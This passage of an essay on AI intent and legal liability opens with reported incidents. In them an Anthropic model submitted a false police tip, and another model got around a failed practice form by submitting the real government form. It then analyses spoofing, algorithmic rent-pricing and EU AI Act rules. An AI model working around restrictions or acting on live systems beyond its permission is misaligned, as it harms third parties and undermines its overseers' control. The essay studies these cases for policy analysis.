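The model was not the only cause of the false tip. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A stricter instruction might have prevented the tip, but in another test the same model was told to stop before the final submission and still submitted the form several times, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page. Cutting off the model's access to the live internet would have prevented the tip.

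Anthropic reads the transcript as the model producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian news report, Anthropic also warns that a model's own explanations are unreliable evidence of its motives. The definition of intention by Ward and colleagues suggests a better kind of evidence. If the model would fill in the form just as readily when the police were certain to receive a false lead anyway, it was not doing so to mislead them.

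The tip also differs from most of the other incidents Anthropic disclosed with it. The company attributes most of them to "persistence", which the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) explains as working around a restriction when a task can't be completed as given. For example, when a practice copy of a government form failed to load, an unreleased model went to the real website and submitted the real form. In the Philadelphia case, the model seems to have met no obstacle.

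Under Davidson's criterion, who acted depends on whether the model can intend anything. If it can, it presumably filled in the form on purpose, so giving the police false information was its action, just as spilling the coffee was the action of the man who thought it was tea. If it can't, the only actions were those of the people at Anthropic who set up the test. In either case the company has to answer for the tip, and the authorities treated it that way, making demands of companies but none of Claude. The police demanded that technology companies prevent such submissions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House now requires AI companies to notify those affected and deal with such incidents.

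The model had no part in the delay. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later. They called the delay "unacceptable". The company had been reviewing its records since July, but it looked first for serious break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems and nothing else as severe. The company then broadened the search to milder cases, some of them much older. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who said that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 visa applications in August 2025, more than a year before the company told the department.

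Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases as "minimal". The company's remedies nevertheless address the model, its tools and the monitoring. It is changing training so that models aren't rewarded for getting around restrictions. It has also tightened the web tools and cut all internal evaluations off from the live internet until it trusts the safeguards. It added automatic detection, which blocked all the reported cases when the company tested it on them.

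There is little room for a responsibility gap here. Anthropic had let a model invent tasks on random live websites without forbidding it to submit forms. It could hardly have predicted a false witness in a murder case, but it could have predicted that someone would eventually receive a form that should never have been sent.

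## Are laws that require intent adequate?

In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to give the police supposed information about a crime if you know you have none. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no information about the murder in Philadelphia when it filled in the form. But nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, and philosophers dispute whether a model can know anything in the relevant sense. The Pennsylvania rule is intent-based, so liability depends on what someone intended or knew. Under an effects-based rule, liability depends on the harm or risk someone caused, whatever they intended.

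People who think that only beings with intentions can act need not worry much about laws that require intent, since every program has people behind it and a court can examine what they wanted. But a court would find no one who intended some of the harms expected by those who think influence can come from position and process.

### Orders that a trader means to cancel

A 2010 US statute bans spoofing in futures markets and defines it as placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel that order before anyone trades on it. In *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*, Judge St. Eve (2016) quotes guidance from the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), that recklessness is not enough to violate the ban and that traders may cancel orders in good faith.

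The ban on spoofing depends on intention because traders can place the same orders honestly or dishonestly. A trader who bids for 100 contracts and withdraws the bid a second later because bad news has come out has done nothing wrong. Another trader may place and withdraw the same bid to make demand look stronger than it is, and the exchange's records of the two bids would be identical.

Regulators therefore look for patterns. In the case before St. Eve, the CFTC accused Igor Oystacher, a Chicago trader, of repeatedly placing orders that at least doubled the number of contracts on display at the best prices. He allegedly cancelled them within a second and almost simultaneously traded in the opposite direction with people the orders had attracted. In its complaint, the CFTC counted at least 1,633 such orders for copper on 14 days in December 2011. After an eight-day hearing, the judge refused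 the injunction the CFTC wanted but imposed some restrictions on Oystacher and his firm.

Prosecutors can also find evidence of intent in a program's design. At the first criminal trial for spoofing, in 2015, a programmer testified that the trader Michael Coscia had asked him for software whose orders would act as decoys. The jury convicted Coscia.

Suppose a firm runs a program like the one in Byrd's experiment, which learned to spoof from its own trading profits. The firm asked only for profit, and nobody there intended to cancel any bids. The program cancels its bids, but the statute applies to persons. Even if the program has intentions, it may not have the one the statute requires, which is an intention, when bidding, to cancel the bid. That is a forward-looking commitment of the kind Bratman described, and a Q-learning program makes none. Its table gives a high value to bidding while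 it holds shares and, a moment later in a new situation, a high value to cancelling. By the test of Ward and colleagues, the program may well intend the price to rise, but the statutory definition doesn't mention price rises.

The firm could still be liable. A separate CFTC rule, which St. Eve also quotes, forbids using a manipulative device "intentionally or recklessly". A supervisor who saw reports of suspicious cancellations and left the program running might well be reckless. But recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so a firm that never examined its program may be less likely to be liable than one that did.

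The law firm Ropes & Gray, summarising an article by its own lawyers, notes that intent is hard to prove when algorithms develop manipulative trading by themselves. It recommends that financial firms document what their users intend and audit their programs regularly. Audits could reveal a program that spoofs, but records of innocent intent would help a financial firm in court without stopping its program from misleading other traders.

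The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 relies much less on intent. Orders count as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader shows that the reasons were legitimate and that the orders followed an accepted market practice. The regulation expressly mentions algorithmic trading and cancelled orders, so it probably covers the learned spoofer. Other parts of the regulation still depend on the person's state of mind. For example, spreading false information counts as manipulation only if the person knew or should have known it was false. A companion directive requires member states to criminalize manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

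We can apply the test of misleading signals without asking whether the program has a mind. Its bids are misleading if they lead other traders to expect purchases that hardly ever follow. But frequent cancellations aren't enough to show this, because honest market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell, also cancel most of their orders as prices move. An investigator would have to show that the program's bids misled people in a way that a market maker's bids don't, for instance because they appeared only when the program had shares to sell.

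### Rents without a meeting

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, requires an agreement. A filling station can legally match its rival's price every day, as long as it decides alone. An agreement requires at least two parties who commit themselves to a common course, which is different from intending to raise prices. Two programs that learn to keep prices high have no obvious way to make such a commitment on their owners' behalf.

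The biggest case so far concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government alleged that RealPage collected confidential data from competing landlords, such as signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used the data to recommend rents to all of those landlords. The government also alleged that RealPage built in "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up.

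Each landlord had its own contract with RealPage. The government argued that by signing up, the landlords agreed to share sensitive information and align their pricing. It relied partly on allegations that RealPage and the landlords understood that the software would align prices and explained this with a saying about a rising tide lifting all ships. The landlords also allegedly discussed pricing strategies at meetings for users of the software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, one of the landlords the department sued, similarly argues that the software was likely to align prices and that its users understood this.

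No court decided whether that amounted to an agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), both sides consented to the judgment without a trial, and RealPage admitted nothing. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported.

The government needed an agreement to bring the case, but the main terms of the judgment would make sense without one. They are closer to an engineering specification:

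- when the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own data and public data;
- when RealPage trains its models, it may use other landlords' confidential data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases;
- landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and each must choose its own settings for accepting recommendations automatically;
- any limits on how fast rents change must be the same for increases and decreases.

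A monitor will check compliance for three years. To do so, the monitor doesn't have to find out what anyone at RealPage wants.

Other cases continue on the agreement theory. A judge let New Jersey's claims proceed because all but one of the landlords had allegedly ceded most of their pricing decisions to RealPage (Koenig, 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*). A similar ruling let the states that had joined the federal case pursue their claims (Perlman, 2026, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*). Renters sued RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators, and obtained settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

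These results show that a law requiring proof of an agreement can deal with algorithms when competitors give confidential information to the same company. They are little evidence that it can when filling stations buy their programs separately. The restrictions on data also wouldn't prevent the price rises that Baek and colleagues simulated, because a landlord with a program like theirs would use only its own past prices and sales, which the judgment allows.

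### What California and New York changed

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers common pricing algorithms, which are methods that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, so the traditional requirement of an agreement remains for this offense. It also forbids users and distributors from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommendations, even without an agreement. Plaintiffs who allege an agreement have to make it plausible in their complaint, but they no longer have to include facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the competitors acted independently.

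New York went further in a law that took effect in December 2025. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that a landlord who "knowingly or recklessly" sets rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function" is automatically party to an unlawful agreement. The law therefore still requires the landlord to be knowing or reckless in its use of the software, but the landlord need not have agreed on anything with another landlord.

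RealPage sued, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily stopped New York's attorney general from enforcing this rule. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that the judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech. Laws that restrict such speech must reasonably fit their purpose. New York's law did not distinguish between confidential and public data, so on the judge's reading it would bar a landlord from hiring a consultant who looks up advertised rents, analyses them with software and suggests a price.

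The judge said the decision was a close call, and New York has asked her to reconsider it. Private plaintiffs can still sue under the blocked rule, and the attorney general can still enforce a separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete.

The differences matter most for two landlords whose separately bought programs learn to keep rents high.

| Rule | What someone has to prove | Does it cover those two landlords? |
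|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | An agreement | No |
| AB 325, ban on agreements | An agreement that involves a common algorithm | No, because they share neither an agreement nor an algorithm |
| AB 325, ban on coercion | That someone used or distributed a common algorithm and coerced others to follow it | No |
| New York's rule for landlords | Knowing or reckless use of coordinating software | Possibly, if the programs collect other landlords' rents |

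Only the broadest rule might cover them, and it has run into trouble because it is so broad. New Jersey's FAIR Act, which takes effect in July 2027, will be another test. According to Lowenstein Sandler, a landlord will break the law just by paying for the services of a covered "coordinator", and the coordinator will break it by facilitating either agreements or parallel pricing.

### "The objective, or the effect"

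Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, and at first sight its rule is effects-based. It covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. A company can't defend itself just by saying that it never had that objective. But several other conditions must hold as well:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones;
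- it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision;
- it causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" brings back some of the difficulty that "or the effect" seemed to remove. If it refers to people's purposes, the ban would not cover a recommender that discovers manipulation by itself, unless its techniques were subliminal. The Act's preamble suggests otherwise, stating that neither the provider nor the deployer need intend significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone having planned it. This broader reading seems better, because "or the effect" would otherwise add very little. A neighbouring ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic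 situation also covers objectives and effects, but omits "purposefully".

The Act's harm threshold excludes more cases than the dispute about purpose does. In the hypothetical case of the Instagram program that learned to show people propaganda and gun advertisements, a viewer who wastes an evening on the videos has probably not suffered significant harm, but the Act might cover a viewer who buys a gun in fear and injures someone, if the program impaired the decision enough. ChatGPT's slight shift towards its users' own politics falls far below the threshold, even though it may affect millions of people. The Act covers harm to persons and groups, which makes it hard to apply to a small effect on each of many people.

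Causation is also hard to prove, because persuasion experiments measure only average effects. The words "reasonably likely" allow regulators to act before harm happens, but regulators must still show that the system changes decisions.

Intent also matters when authorities set the penalty for a violation, because they have to consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. The fine can be up to €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

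### Risky agents without intentions

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin propose a general solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They think that present AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, and that intent-based rules might therefore give the programs' users immunity. They don't want to hold the programs responsible either. They model responsibility on that of an employer or other principal who answers for an agent, except that this agent has no mind. On this model, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used a program instead of a person.

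The law already has two ways of doing without proof of a state of mind, and Ayres and Balkin would use both. Courts can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They can also apply an objective standard to the people who design, maintain and use the program. Where a rule requires proof that a human being acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, these people would instead have to act reasonably. Where the law already sets a stricter standard, as it does for people who manage someone else's money, that standard would still apply.

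Ayres and Balkin use defamation and copyright as examples. If a chatbot invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person, it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot lied. They compare the chatbot to a defective product and would ask whether its designers tested it, filtered its output and warned users.

The program that learned to spoof cancels nearly all of certain bids, so cancellation is a foreseeable consequence, and a court would presume that the program intended it. But cancellation is just as foreseeable for an honest market maker's program, so the presumption would make both programs spoofers. A court could avoid this by applying the presumption to the false impression of demand instead of the cancellation, which would bring US law close to the EU's test of misleading signals.

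The objective standard works better. A court would examine how the firm designed and supervised the program. Anyone who rewards a program for profit and lets it place and cancel bids can now foresee spoofing, because it has occurred in published experiments. A careful firm would test the program in a simulated market, watch for suspicious patterns and stop the program if any appeared.

Care may not be enough to protect the other traders, however, since even the programs that Byrd discouraged from spoofing may have done it in ways the detector missed. If the firm had done everything reasonable, the other traders would have to bear their losses. Similarly, a US Senate bill of December 2023, which Ayres and Balkin cite, would have removed the intent requirement for violations of securities law that involve AI, but exempted anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

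Ayres and Balkin's reason for treating programs differently from people is less convincing than their proposal. They argue that the law requires a guilty mind mainly to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court held that a person can be punished for online threats only if they had some understanding that their statements were threatening, because fear of prosecution may keep people from saying lawful things. A program has no liberty to lose and can't be frightened into silence. But Ayres and Balkin also insist that the interests really at stake are always those of human beings, who can be frightened. A firm that expects to be sued whenever its program cancels too many bids may withdraw a legitimate program from the market.

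### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, object to giving up on intent so quickly. They argue that courts have never been able to look into people's minds and have often not tried to. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court made him sell because the buyer could reasonably take him seriously. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or adding up what several employees knew. On this view, intent is a tool for deciding which promises bind, who deserves blame and which risks need closer attention. A court can apply it to an AI system's behaviour without deciding whether the system has a mind or making it a legal person.

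Gervais and Nay list five factors that favour treating behaviour as intentional:

- the system chooses its own means;
- it persists with an objective when it meets obstacles;
- its designers made it in a way that leads people to rely on it;
- nobody can fully explain how it works;
- it operates in a sensitive field such as finance or health care, or deals with vulnerable people.

Whether an AI system's behaviour counts as intentional may depend on the area of law, so the same behaviour could be intentional in a claim for damages but not in a prosecution. In every case, a human being or a company is legally responsible for it.

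The learned spoofer fits this list fairly well. It found its own method, other traders relied on its bids, and finance is a sensitive field. We could test its persistence by changing the market and seeing whether it found another way to raise the price. So a court could treat its spoofing as intentional in a civil case and attribute it to the firm, as it would an employee's fraud on the job. An employer can be liable for such a fraud even if it supervised the employee carefully. A firm careful enough to avoid liability under Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonableness might therefore still be liable under this one.

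Gervais and Nay apply criminal law to a trading system that develops manipulation by itself. They look for guilt in the decision to use the system, since the system itself can't be a proper object of blame. Someone who knows that a system pursues its objective in unpredictable ways, and releases it into a market without safeguards, may be reckless. Someone who deliberately avoids testing it may be wilfully blind, which courts treat as knowledge. The doctrine of wilful blindness repairs part of the weakness in the CFTC's rule on recklessness, because a firm could no longer protect itself by not testing its system. But recklessness would still not be enough for spoofing. To change that, lawmakers would have to amend the ban or create a new offence of endangering markets, a type of offence that Gervais and Nay recommend using sparingly.

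Gervais and Nay support their proposal with two experiments. In one, a coding agent had to build a server while files, permissions and settings kept failing. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different objective. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times. They always reached a deal, and they invented budget limits and costs that weren't in their instructions. Gervais and Nay conclude that companies can foresee such tactics. That seems right for negotiating agents. The experiments are less informative about trading programs, and persisting with a task that someone has just assigned is rather weak evidence that a system has anything like a purpose of its own.

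The five factors can suggest intent in a system that has no relevant goal. The newspaper's forecaster, whose published forecasts made bank runs more likely, satisfies three of them if it is too complex to explain, readers trust it and it operates in finance. Yet the version that its makers only refit to past outcomes has no goal that concerns banks. Opacity and a sensitive setting are good reasons to demand more care, or to make a company prove that it wasn't at fault, but they are poor evidence that a system did something on purpose. Gervais and Nay could reply that this doesn't matter if intent is only a tool, but then it would be clearer to say that the company owes stricter care, without using the word "intentional".

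The two proposals are closer than Gervais and Nay suggest when they cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of denying that AI can have intentions. Both pairs are willing to ascribe intentions to AI for legal purposes, and both hold people liable. A case that Gervais and Nay discuss would probably have the same outcome under either proposal. The family of a fourteen-year-old who had killed himself sued the company Character.AI, whose chatbot he had become attached to. The judge let the case proceed based on the chatbot's design and the harms the company could have foreseen, so the judge did not need to decide what the chatbot had intended.

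### What a requirement of intent protects

The first argument for requiring intent is that it gives people fair warning of what is illegal. A trader who bids only when she is willing to buy can be sure that she isn't spoofing. Under a rule about misleading signals, she would also have to judge how other people will read her orders. A rule against causing high prices would put a filling station's owner in a worse position. If pricing software raises margins only once every local station has it, as the German study suggests, the first owner to install it does no harm at first but might become liable when another station buys it.

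This is a serious objection to fining people for effects they couldn't foresee, but a precise description of the forbidden conduct can warn them better than a requirement of intent. A programmer can check whether software uses a competitor's confidential data, as the RealPage judgment requires, without considering anyone's motives. New York's rule contained the words "knowingly or recklessly" but still seemed likely to cover ordinary consultants, because its description of what landlords must not do was vague.

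Intent also separates wrongdoing from accident. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which a man had collected old bomb casings that he believed were abandoned. The Supreme Court held that the government could not convict him of stealing its property without proving criminal intent. A conviction expresses blame, and it would lose that meaning if courts convicted both a trader who ordered decoys and one whose program discovered them without the trader noticing. Gervais and Nay likewise warn that stretching the idea of a guilty mind could damage the credibility of criminal law.

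The argument for requiring intent is strong for punishment but weak elsewhere. Traders who lose money to misleading orders are no better off when nobody meant to mislead them. EU market law already requires criminal penalties only for intentional conduct, while letting regulators act against misleading orders even when there was no intent to mislead. A court could order the owner of a trading system that learned to spoof to switch it off and give back the profits, without implying that the owner is a criminal.

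Defenders of intent requirements worry most that laws without them would punish ordinary competition. Cancelling orders, matching a rival's price and taking advice on rents are usually harmless and often useful. If regulators punished sellers merely because their prices rose together, sellers might stop looking at each other's prices. The informed sellers in Wu and Zeevi's paper relied on that information to compete.

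But an intent-based rule puts careful firms at a competitive disadvantage. The more decisions a firm leaves to a program, the less anyone at the firm intends, so the firm that supervises its programs least has the best defence. The doctrine of wilful blindness limits this defence only where somebody suspected a problem. A firm that never thought about the problem is still protected from liability, and it saves the money that a more careful competitor spends on testing.

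Evidence of intent remains useful even under an effects-based rule, because effects are often hard to prove. Economists still disagree about the strength of the evidence on pricing programs, but a manager's remark that the software will raise everyone's rents shows what effect an insider expected. A court can use such a remark as evidence without making intent a condition of liability.

The two filling stations remain the hardest case. Neither owner agreed to anything, and each may have taken reasonable care, so drivers have no claim under Ayres and Balkin's standard or the Sherman Act. A regulator might still be able to lower prices, even if nobody is to blame. If prices are high because each program has misestimated demand, the regulator could require the programs to keep varying their prices independently, which brought prices down in Wu and Zeevi's simulations. That wouldn't necessarily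 help if the programs had learned to punish price cuts, so the regulator would first have to find out how they work.
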